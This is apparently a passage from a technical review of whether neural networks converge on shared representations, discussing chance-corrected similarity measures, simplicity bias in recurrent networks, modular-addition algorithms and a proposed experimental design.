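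3. Compute the score again, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat with new shuffles, 200 to 500 times in all.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
5. If the real score *s* is no higher than τ, the corrected score is 0. Otherwise it is

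$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The correction leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.25, and a larger one scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.44. Both corrected scores are about 0.20, so all of the apparent rise came from the higher threshold.

The threshold rises with width in real networks. In two families of vision transformers whose members differ in size but not in training data or objective, the threshold had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two models being compared.

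### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures from the original work. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's rank in predicting text. Procrustes similarity, which they calculated for fewer pairs, measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other.

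| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour agreement. The correction mainly removed CKA's tendency to rise with the language model's capability. Neighbour agreement kept this tendency because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*, which are the same for every model. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no similarity after correction, so the models matched on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are.

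The loss of the CKA trend may partly come from the correction. Suppose a model has two layers. One scores 0.55 with a chance level of 0.20, and the other scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.48. The highest real score comes from the first layer, but the highest shuffled score comes from the second, so the test subtracts about 0.48 from 0.55 and gives a corrected score of 0.13. Correcting the first layer by itself would give 0.44. The test still correctly detects whether any layers match better than chance, but it can understate by how much. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold closely followed the layer with the highest chance level in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its similarity to vision models:

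| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend had the same sign as the uncorrected one in all four families. The correction changed the trend in unbiased CKA by at most 0.06 within any family, whereas Gröger and colleagues saw the trend vanish. However, Gröger and colleagues measured something different, because they pooled the families and ranked models by capability. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

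The claim that neighbour agreement grows with model size is less robust than the correction alone suggests, because it depends on clipping extreme activations. Huh and colleagues' procedure does this before scaling each vector to unit length. With clipping, BLOOMZ's middle layers had a size trend of 0.84 in neighbour agreement. When Shi and colleagues left it out, the trend reversed to −0.92. There is a good reason to clip, since larger language models often have a few units with enormous activations that can dominate the distances between inputs.

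The correction therefore weakens one piece of evidence for the capacity hypothesis, the rise in raw CKA as models get wider. The rise in neighbour agreement remains, but that is a weaker kind of convergence than a shared representation. The test also can't rule out the sceptics' explanations that models are alike because they share an architecture or training data, since shuffling removes only similarity that would arise between mismatched inputs.

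### Size, performance, data and training

The remaining trend also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because better language models generally have both more parameters and more training data. Pythia is more informative than most model families because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. Larger Pythia models were still more similar to vision models, so differences in training data can't explain the increase. But larger Pythia models also predict text better, so the cause could be either size or performance.

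Other comparisons show that representations can become more alike without a change in model size. Gröger and colleagues found that further training on labelled videos made video models' neighbours match those of language models more closely. Morcos and colleagues trained networks of one size on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, until both groups fitted the training data almost perfectly. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another than networks trained on random labels were. The random-label networks were no more similar to one another than to the true-label networks, although they had all learned the same random labels. Size and training loss were the same in both groups, so the difference must have come from having something general to learn.

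Training settings mattered too. The representations of 200 networks of identical design fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, even though all the networks reached a similar training loss. Longer training can also change a representation without changing performance. Morcos and colleagues found that many directions in a network's representation kept shifting long after its performance had levelled off, while others settled early.

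Vyas and colleagues' experiment comes closer to varying size alone. But where their wide networks had the same loss at different widths, they were already so alike that extra width could hardly make them more similar. On the harder tasks, where width did affect similarity, it also changed the loss.

Research on brains has run into the same difficulty. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans and concluded that larger models tend to resemble brain activity more. But two of the studies suggest that size isn't the cause. In one, widening a model's internal representation without improving its performance could make it worse at predicting brain activity. In the other, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. After they removed what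 the untrained models could already predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. The collection is useful here because some of the models differ mainly in size, and others are the same size but differ in other ways. They measured similarity mainly with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

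The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representation resembled that of the best predictor, UMA Medium, which has 1.4 billion parameters. In some families, larger models performed better. For example, three EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data have 31, 87 and 154 million parameters, and the larger ones were more accurate and had representations closer to UMA Medium's. But the differences within a family were small, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models of very different sizes learn very similar representations.

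Models of nearly equal size could differ more:

- **Training data.** An eSEN model was more like an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same materials than like another eSEN model trained on different ones. Both eSEN models have about 30 million parameters.
- **Training method.** Orb V3 models have about 25 million parameters. Those trained with a penalty for changing their energy prediction when a structure is rotated closely resembled models with rotational symmetry built in. Those trained without the penalty did not.

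The best predictor was not always a large model. On small molecules it was one of the 25-million-parameter Orb models, and more accurate models generally had representations closer to that model's. One exception, MACE-OFF, was accurate on these molecules but had a quite different representation. Another test, with a wider range of molecules, suggested that what MACE-OFF had learned did not transfer as well.

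Most of the models that predict energies had trained on materials, so even the small molecules were unlike their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues also gave these models larger, more complex molecules, which were unfamiliar to most of them. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, and their representations contained little information, most of it shared across models. By two measures of overall structure, the models were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, but by the neighbour-based measure they were less alike. Models resembled those with the same training data when given familiar materials, but those with the same architecture when given the larger molecules.

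## Whether simplicity bias makes independent networks agree

If a preference for simple solutions causes convergence, independent networks should agree even on tasks with several quite different solutions. Most experiments on this use small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. Neuroscientists train them on tasks borrowed from animal experiments, and the networks are small enough for researchers to work out how each one solves its task.

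### Dynamic collapse

In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 recurrent networks on a memory task. Each network receives a point on a circle and must reproduce it after a delay with no input. The starting weights ranged from zero to values so large that the untrained network's activity was chaotic. In one chaotic example, the activity before training had about 40 dimensions.

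After training, the networks typically used the same mechanism whatever their starting weights. Their activity settled onto a ring of fixed points, which are states the network stays in unless disturbed, and each position on the ring stored one angle. Hazelden and colleagues call this dynamic collapse. Networks with larger starting weights still used more dimensions, so the match was not complete.

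They trace the collapse to a bottleneck in gradient descent. A training step carries the error back through time, converts it into a change in the weights, and so alters the activity when the network next runs. The first and last stages can carry changes in many directions, but the middle one can't. In a simple recurrent network, the influence of an error at one moment on the network's behaviour at another is proportional to

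$$k=u\cdot u'+r\cdot r'$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the inputs at the two moments and $r$ and $r'$ are the activities. If the inputs and activities span only a few dimensions, so do the changes that training can make. This stage had only about seven effective dimensions even in networks with the largest starting weights.

The bottleneck explains why training ends in a low-dimensional solution, but not why it ends in the same one each time. In a second experiment, the team trained 20 networks on four versions of the task, which differed in whether the network had to reproduce the angle or its opposite, and in whether there was a delay. In every run, versions with the same response rule came to share directions of activity at about the same point in training. When the starting weights were very large, the pattern of sharing became less predictable.

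### Training networks to be different

Dynamic collapse could mean that the task has only one good solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by penalising networks for resembling earlier ones. They used three tasks:

- **Context-dependent integration.** The network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue, and outputs the running total of the cued stream.
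- **Three-bit flip-flop.** Pulses arrive on three channels, and the network outputs the sign of the latest pulse on each.
- **MemoryPro.** This is the angle task that Hazelden and colleagues used.

They first trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 learned the solution that earlier studies had reported. On the first two tasks, a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

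The search for alternatives then went as follows:

1. Take one ordinary network as the reference.
2. Train a new network on the same task with the loss $\mathcal L+\lambda S$, where $\mathcal L$ is the task error, $S$ is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Train a third network with a penalty for predicting either of the first two.

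The penalty excludes the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks with the right output must match there. It is based on how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's. If it had used CKA, or prediction of the new network from the old one, the new network could have lowered the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity while keeping the old solution in a few dimensions.

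| Task | Ordinary solution | Alternatives | Where an alternative did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | two lines of fixed points | oscillations | very noisy input |
| Flip-flop | eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube | oscillations around unstable points | very noisy input |
| MemoryPro | a ring of fixed points | a code for the angle that rotates during the delay | high noise and a long delay after a brief stimulus |

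The alternatives also encoded information differently. In the integration task, a linear readout could identify the relevant stream from an ordinary network's activity, but only a nonlinear readout could do so with similar accuracy for the first alternative.

So other working solutions existed, but ordinary training missed them in all 40 runs. Something in the way the networks train, and not the task alone, made them agree. This strongly supports the idea that a shared bias selects one solution from many. It also shows that networks can agree on a solution that is not the best one for harder conditions, so agreement is poor evidence that they have found an optimal representation.

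Under the conditions used in training, however, ordinary networks usually performed better, and the flip-flop alternatives made small but visible errors. Training may have favoured the usual solution partly because its loss was lower, not only because it was simpler. The result is also based on just two alternatives per task. Qian and Pehlevan suggest trying the method on networks that learn many tasks, where, under the contravariance principle, alternatives should be harder to find.

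### Tasks on which ordinary training finds several solutions

On other tasks, networks disagree even when nothing in their training pushes them to. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks with 20 to 50 units each on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, "ready" and "set", and has to produce a "go" pulse after an interval equal to the one between them.

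Some networks tracked both intervals with the same sequence of activity. In effect, they counted down from the longest interval and jumped to an earlier point when "set" arrived. Others used separate regions of activity for the two intervals. Both kinds performed well on the intervals they were trained on, but when "set" came unusually late, the first kind could produce "go" before "set" arrived.

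Turner and colleagues sorted the networks by which states they could reach and how inputs moved them between states. Four types accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. If those four were equally common, two randomly chosen networks would share a type only about 22% of the time, though the chance would be higher if one type dominated. Architecture also affected which types appeared. The most common type among GRU networks, which are recurrent networks with extra controls on what to remember, appeared in none of the 400 plain networks.

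Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 even smaller networks, each with two neurons, to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some networks settled near the target, some circled through it, and some passed it on the way to another state. Some of these solutions lay in isolated regions of weight space, so the starting weights largely determined which one a network reached.

Turner and colleagues also tested networks on context-dependent integration and found that they differed only in degree, much as Qian and Pehlevan later found. Turner's group conjectures that networks agree when a task requires an informative output at every moment, and vary when only the final output matters. Integration and the flip-flop task fit this conjecture. MemoryPro fits it less well, because networks trained on it agree even though their output carries no information about the angle until the delay ends.

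*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) describes 20 networks trained to switch between four rhythms. The output was only loosely specified, because the loss measured only how much of its power fell in the right frequency band. The networks switched rhythm by activating different units, by shifting their average activity or by changing the timing between units. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms differed from run to run. Other features were constant across runs, such as a separate population of units for the slowest rhythm.

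### Small weights or low activity

Networks can also learn different solutions because they minimise different quantities. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a network that receives a number as a brief pulse and has to output it after a delay $\tau$. They asked which solutions are best when weights, activity or sensitivity to noise is penalised.

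If large weights are penalized, the best linear network holds the number in a single pattern of activity that hardly fades. If activity is penalized, the best networks pass the signal through a long series of patterns and amplify it just before the output is due. With *N* units, the total activity can't fall below $\tau/N$, and a chain of units comes within a constant factor of this limit. Nonlinear networks showed a similar divide. Once the penalty on activity was strong enough, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks relied on carefully timed bursts.

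Low activity also conflicts with resistance to noise. If $E_x$ is the total activity for a pulse of size one and $E_q$ measures how strongly internal noise disturbs the output, then

$$E_x\,E_q\ge\tau^2$$

so halving the activity doubles the lowest possible sensitivity to noise.

Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the small-weight one, which helps explain why ordinary networks agree on persistent memories. This agreement may not extend to a system that trains or evolves under a different objective, since it could do the same task just as well in a different way. Qian and Pehlevan compared their networks with recordings from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue. The networks with moderately low activity and training noise matched best, not those with the smallest weights. Brains may therefore not share the bias toward small weights that makes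 these artificial networks agree.

### One algorithm or two

Researchers can study the same networks and disagree about whether those networks learned the same solution. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. Many of these networks arranged the numbers around a circle, in an order set by a number called the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers follow their usual order, and at frequency 17 each number sits 17 places further round than the one before.

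Zhong and colleagues described two ways of using the circle:

- **Clock.** The network adds the two numbers' angles. This requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention can perform.
- **Pizza.** The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer.

The pizza method has a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91.4% accurate with three.

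Networks seemed to use the clock method when they had ordinary attention and the pizza method when their attention was fixed at a constant. Between these extremes, the switch from one method to the other was sharp, although all the networks were perfectly accurate. This looked like strong evidence that a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm. Each group of units with the same frequency narrows the answer to numbers close together on the group's circle, and the groups together leave only one answer. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly: if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

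In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then compared the representations themselves. The input to each first-layer unit is roughly the sum of two waves, one depending on the first number and one on the second. The activity of a group of units forms a flat disc, as in the pizza method, if the two waves have the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions if the phases are independent. The team found the disc in networks with either kind of attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a clock. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus. Since a linear projection turns the torus into the disc, the team regards all these networks as using one family of shapes.

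Whether this counts as a shared representation depends on the measure. Consider idealised first layers with one frequency each, compared over all pairs of numbers:

| First network | Second network | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| disc, frequency 17 | disc, frequency 17 | 1 |
| disc, frequency 17 | torus, frequency 17 | 0.71 |
| disc, frequency 17 | disc, frequency 21 | 0 |

The last pair has the same algorithm and the same shape, but its CKA is zero because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are scattered around the other. A linear stitching map between the two layers would also fail.

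Simplicity bias can't remove this difference. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable factor turns any frequency into any other and leaves the addition table intact. All 29 distinct frequencies are therefore equally simple, and which ones a network learns depends on chance. If two networks each learn three frequencies at random, with equal strength, their CKA is about 0.10 on average.

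The networks thus have the same outputs and the same outline of the algorithm, and their representations mostly have the same shape, but their kernels may hardly match. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about kernels, so the later work on modular addition supports a looser kind of convergence than the hypothesis proposes. Even this looser convergence may not occur in every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

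### Architecture or training

The bias could come from the architecture, from gradient descent or from both. To separate them, *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights. It used three measures, which agreed closely: how rapidly the output varies across the input space, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses.

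Nearly all random networks with ReLU units computed simple functions, however large their weights. With other nonlinear functions, such as sine or tanh, complexity rose sharply as the weights grew. Complexity fell with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity at each layer. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, raised complexity. The bias therefore comes from certain popular components rather than from neural networks in general.

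These preferences carried over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks on a modular arithmetic task whose answer changes rapidly with the input. ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded once the team had tuned them to favour more complex functions.

In another test, each picture showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and both predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate bias learned the digit best. Networks trained on the same data can therefore learn different features if their components differ. Teney and colleagues also note that their measures do not capture much of what distinguishes architectures, because different nonlinear functions produced visibly different patterns.

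*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also separates the effect of architecture from that of training. It varied the simplicity bias of small networks by changing the scale of their random weights. The networks' initial preference for each function, combined with how well the function fitted the data, predicted which functions gradient descent found. The usual bias was strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. That may still not be enough to make networks agree, as the earlier example of one 10-bit function and 1,024 20-bit ones showed.

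The amount of data also affects which solution the bias favours. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and the data it fails to explain. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.10 bits per example unexplained, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.05. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 20,000 examples, and the better rule gives the shorter total after that. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this account predicts. Two networks with the same bias could therefore disagree because one had seen more data.

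Common components may explain part of the similarity among today's models. Most use ReLU or a similar activation function, residual connections and layer normalisation, so they start training with similar biases. Habit is not the only reason for these choices. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to design the activation function for each task. The best functions for image tasks were nearly identical to those already in common use, but functions that favoured more complex solutions did better on several other tasks.

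### Whether the bias grows with size

Huh and colleagues' argument requires simplicity bias to strengthen as models grow, but the measurements give little support for this. In Teney and colleagues' random networks, width had no effect on complexity, because the contributions of a layer's units average out. Depth made no difference with ReLU and raised complexity with most other activation functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction in their small networks with yes-or-no outputs, where adding layers beyond the second shifted the functions towards lower complexity.

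These measurements concern functions computed by untrained networks, not the representations of large trained ones. The modular-addition transformers offer a rough check on trained networks, and their results suggest the opposite. The share that arranged the numbers in circles fell from 34% with one layer to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. However, nobody has shown that circles are the simplest solution for a transformer.

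## Experiments that can tell the three causes apart

Most experiments so far varied one cause without establishing what else changed with it. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, came closest to separating the causes. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each of 68 conditions, and varied task complexity, the strength of feature learning, network size and regularization. They trained each network until it reached a loss set for its task, so networks that differed only in seed performed about equally well.

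Each network learned one of four tasks: remembering the latest pulse on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, or tracking a position from speed and direction. The team then measured solution degeneracy (how much equally good networks differ) at three levels.

- **Behaviour.** The networks received sequences twice as long as those in training, and the team measured how much the results varied. An earlier version of the study under the same title, by Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), divided the standard deviation of the networks' performance by its mean. Two networks can have the same loss and make different errors, so this may miss some differences.
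- **Dynamics.** Dynamical similarity analysis combines a network's activity at each moment with its recent past, then fits a matrix *A* that predicts the next moment from the current one. The distance between two networks is what remains after the best rotation *Q*:

$$d_{\text{dyn}}=\min_{Q}\lVert A_1-QA_2Q^{-1}\rVert_F$$

- **Weights.** The team compared the recurrent weight matrices after reordering them to match as well as possible. In the 2024 version the distance was

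$$d_{\text{weights}}=\min_{P_1,P_2}\lVert W_1-P_1W_2P_2\rVert_F$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ reorder rows and columns, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
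| Stronger regularization | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The paper plots these effects as curves with standard errors, and its summary table marks every effect with the same three arrows. The paper therefore shows the direction of each effect but doesn't rank the causes by strength.

In a plain-language account with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest two reasons why harder tasks make weights diverge. A harder task needs more dimensions of weight space, so its solutions may lie further apart. It also moves the weights further from their random starting point.

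The result for weights and network size needs more caution. When widths differ, the team divides the weight distance by the number of weights. For two unrelated matrices whose entries have a fixed typical magnitude, doubling the width doubles the distance but quadruples the number of weights, so the score halves even though the matrices are no more alike. In the 2024 version, changing the network size moved weights and dynamics in opposite directions.

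### Separating size from the learning regime

Widening a network often pushes it towards the lazy limit, where it relies on its random starting features. In these recurrent networks, laziness made the dynamics less alike, so it could hide an effect of size. Huang and colleagues controlled for this by scaling the output as

$$f(t)=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\,W_{\text{readout}}\,\phi(h(t))$$

where *N* is the width, *h* the activity and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the output, so the weights have to change more to fit the task, and feature learning is stronger. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1, wider networks had more similar dynamics on all four tasks.

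Without the control, the widest networks on the three-bit memory task became lazier and their dynamics became less alike. The control did not change the trend on the other tasks.

Task complexity had no equivalent control. Harder tasks caused stronger feature learning, which by itself made the networks' dynamics more alike. Part of the effect of difficulty may therefore come from how the networks trained rather than from harder tasks having fewer solutions. The stopping rule also varied with difficulty in at least one case, because the 2024 version set the loss threshold three times as high for tracking a position in three dimensions as in two.

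According to the capacity hypothesis, large networks are alike because they get closer to the best solution. Stopping small and large networks at the same loss mostly removes that advantage, but the larger networks were still more alike. This supports the hypothesis's prediction but points to a different cause, such as averaging over many units.

The regularization result supports the idea that a shared preference makes networks agree. The team added a penalty to the loss that favoured either low-rank weights or weights of zero, and both penalties made networks more alike at every level. But they never weakened the networks' usual simplicity bias. They also changed one factor at a time, so the study can't show whether the effect of one cause depends on another.

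The three hypotheses are about kernels, and dynamical similarity analysis is designed to ignore the geometry that kernels measure. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues also compared representational geometry using SVCCA, a version of CCA limited to each network's main directions of variation, and found that it did not follow the same pattern as dynamics. This may be partly due to the choice of measure, since *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists SVCCA among the measures whose scaling trends largely disappear after correction for chance. Even so, their study is better evidence that networks come to compute in similar ways than that they come to share a representation.

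### A design that crosses all three causes

A fuller test would train networks under all twelve combinations of task count (few or many), network size (small or large) and simplicity bias (weak, normal or strong).

**Tasks.** Meng and colleagues point out that if a network trains on one task at a time, adding tasks changes either the total amount of training or the amount per task. An experiment can avoid this by giving every input sixteen labels, one per task, and giving the network an output for each. The few-task networks train on one output and the many-task networks on all sixteen, with the losses averaged. Both kinds of network train on the same inputs in the same order, and each task a network learns gets the same number of training examples.

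The many-task networks still receive more labels, so a control group could learn sixteen rescaled copies of one task, which add labels but no new constraint. Some pairs of many-task networks should also have no tasks in common, because Huh and colleagues' claim covers models trained on different tasks.

**Size and final loss.** The experiment should vary width while holding depth, architecture and the strength of feature learning constant. It should compare small and large networks at equal loss, and again after each has trained until its loss stops falling. If the large networks' representations are more alike than the small networks' only in the second comparison, the greater similarity comes from reaching better solutions, as the capacity hypothesis says.

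**Simplicity bias.** In Qian and Pehlevan's memory task, changing one parameter, $\lambda$, can shift the bias in either direction. The networks minimise total activity plus $\lambda$ times the squared weights, so a large $\lambda$ favours the single persistent pattern, which has rank one, and a small $\lambda$ favours the high-rank chain. In a simplified version, the best chain length is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so making $\lambda$ 10,000 times smaller makes the chain ten times longer.

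A small $\lambda$ replaces the preference for small weights with a preference for low activity, so networks may still agree, but on a different solution. In other networks, experimenters could strengthen the bias with a low-rank penalty and weaken it by starting tanh networks from larger weights. Larger starting weights can also change the learning regime, which experimenters would need to correct for. Qian and Pehlevan's penalty for resembling earlier networks lowers similarity directly, so it isn't suitable for weakening the bias, but it would be useful for checking whether a cell has other good solutions at all.

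**Other settings.** The optimizer, batch size, learning rate and noise should be the same in every cell. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, show that noise inside a linear recurrent network can strongly narrow the choice among otherwise equivalent solutions. The effect of this noise can also change abruptly at a threshold when the size of the weights is limited, so a weight penalty may act differently at different noise levels. The learning rate can matter as much. When Meng and colleagues trained networks on new permutation tasks from twenty examples, earlier training on sixteen tasks improved performance by 11.7 percentage points at one learning rate and 3.0 at another.

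### How many networks, and how to compare them

Twenty networks in a cell give 190 pairs, but each network appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Suppose each pair's score is an average plus a contribution from each network, with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and a remainder specific to the pair, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The variance of a cell's average over *k* networks is then

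$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{k}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{k(k-1)}$$

The first term dominates, so precision depends mainly on the number of networks. The table gives the smallest effects that the design would detect 80% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.05. It uses the eight cells with weak or strong bias.

| Seeds per cell | Effect of one cause | Change in that effect when another cause varies |
|---|---|---|
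| 3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Most of Park's comparisons use three seeds, which is enough to detect a large effect like the one Park found, but not the interactions that would separate the causes. Twenty seeds is a reasonable minimum for those, though this number depends on assumed values that a pilot study should replace.

The main measures should be unbiased CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score, computed at layers chosen in advance and on the same test inputs in every cell. The inputs should be the same because, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, a representation depends on the data as well as the model. Linear stitching should be used alongside these measures because the directions with the most variance dominate CKA, and in Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity networks those were not the directions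 that most influenced the output.

In transformers, the residual stream is also a better place to compare angles than the queries or keys used in attention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that attention multiplies these two sets of vectors together, so an invertible change to one can cancel a matching change to the other. Angles between queries can therefore change while the model's function stays the same. The residual stream doesn't have this problem.

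Each score needs two baselines, one from shuffled inputs and one from untrained networks of the same width. The outcome is the increase over the untrained networks, after correcting for chance.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The next table gives the similarity that each cause would produce alone. The networks train until their loss stops falling. Cells with the normal bias should fall between those with weak and strong bias. The last column applies Yamins and Nayebi's lower bound on the share of matching units, *m*/*d*. The assumed values are 20 units needed for one task and 60 for sixteen, in a layer of 100 units for small networks and 400 for large ones.

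| Tasks | Size | Bias | Task-generality | Capacity | Simplicity bias | Guaranteed unit match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | small | weak | low | low | low | 20% |
| few | small | strong | low | low | high | 20% |
| few | large | weak | low | high | low | 5% |
| few | large | strong | low | high | high | 5% |
| many | small | weak | high | low | low | 60% |
| many | small | strong | high | low | high | 60% |
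| many | large | weak | high | high | low | 15% |
| many | large | strong | high | high | high | 15% |

Three cells are especially informative because only one hypothesis predicts high similarity in each. The simplicity bias hypothesis predicts it in small networks with few tasks and a strong bias, the capacity hypothesis in large networks with few tasks and a weak bias, and the task generality hypothesis in small networks with many tasks and a weak bias. The theorem's lower bound on similarity is strongest for small networks with many tasks, whereas the capacity hypothesis predicts high similarity in large ones. High similarity in large networks would not contradict the bound, but similarity below it would, if the networks met the theorem's conditions.

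More than one cause may be at work, and the interactions can help to separate them.

| Hypothesis | Where the effect should be largest | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-generality | Weak bias, because a strong one may already have selected a solution | Sixteen different tasks make networks no more alike than sixteen copies of one task |
| Capacity | Many tasks, because small networks fall furthest short there | Large networks reach a clearly lower loss but are no more alike than small ones |
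| Simplicity bias | Few tasks and large networks, because more solutions fit | Similarity stays the same when the bias changes, even though other good solutions exist |
| Simplicity bias grows with size | Large networks with their normal bias | Large networks have no stronger bias than small ones, by a measure chosen in advance |

If the effect of model size disappears once the experimenters equalise the strength of the simplicity bias, size was acting through that bias. The tasks must also leave room for similarity to rise, because if it is already near 1 in most conditions, a second cause will seem to add nothing.

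### Which versions of the hypotheses can fail

The task-generality hypothesis is partly a tautology, like the contravariance principle behind it. The claim that more general models are more alike is empirical, but it can't be proved wrong until someone defines a task. Without a definition, next-word prediction could count as thousands of tasks if language models resemble vision models, and as one narrow task if they don't. Yamins and Nayebi similarly object that the original contravariance principle did not define difficulty or the size of the solution set mathematically. Comparing training on sixteen different tasks with training on sixteen copies of one task gives the hypothesis more chance to fail, because the experimenter counts the tasks before training.

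A function class that includes a smaller one must contain a solution at least as good as the smaller one's best, so no experiment can refute that part of the capacity hypothesis. The claim that large models converge on the optimum is hard to refute if its defenders can always reply that the models were too small or poorly trained. Specifying the optimum makes the claim much easier to test.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues' proposed endpoint, the probability distribution over events in the world, is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A more definite reading, which the paper also describes, makes the endpoint a kernel of pointwise mutual information:

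$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 4% of the time, that is four times the chance rate of 1%, so the PMI is log 4. In an artificial world with known probabilities, an experimenter could calculate the PMI of every pair of events, called the PMI kernel, and check whether the representations of larger networks approach it.

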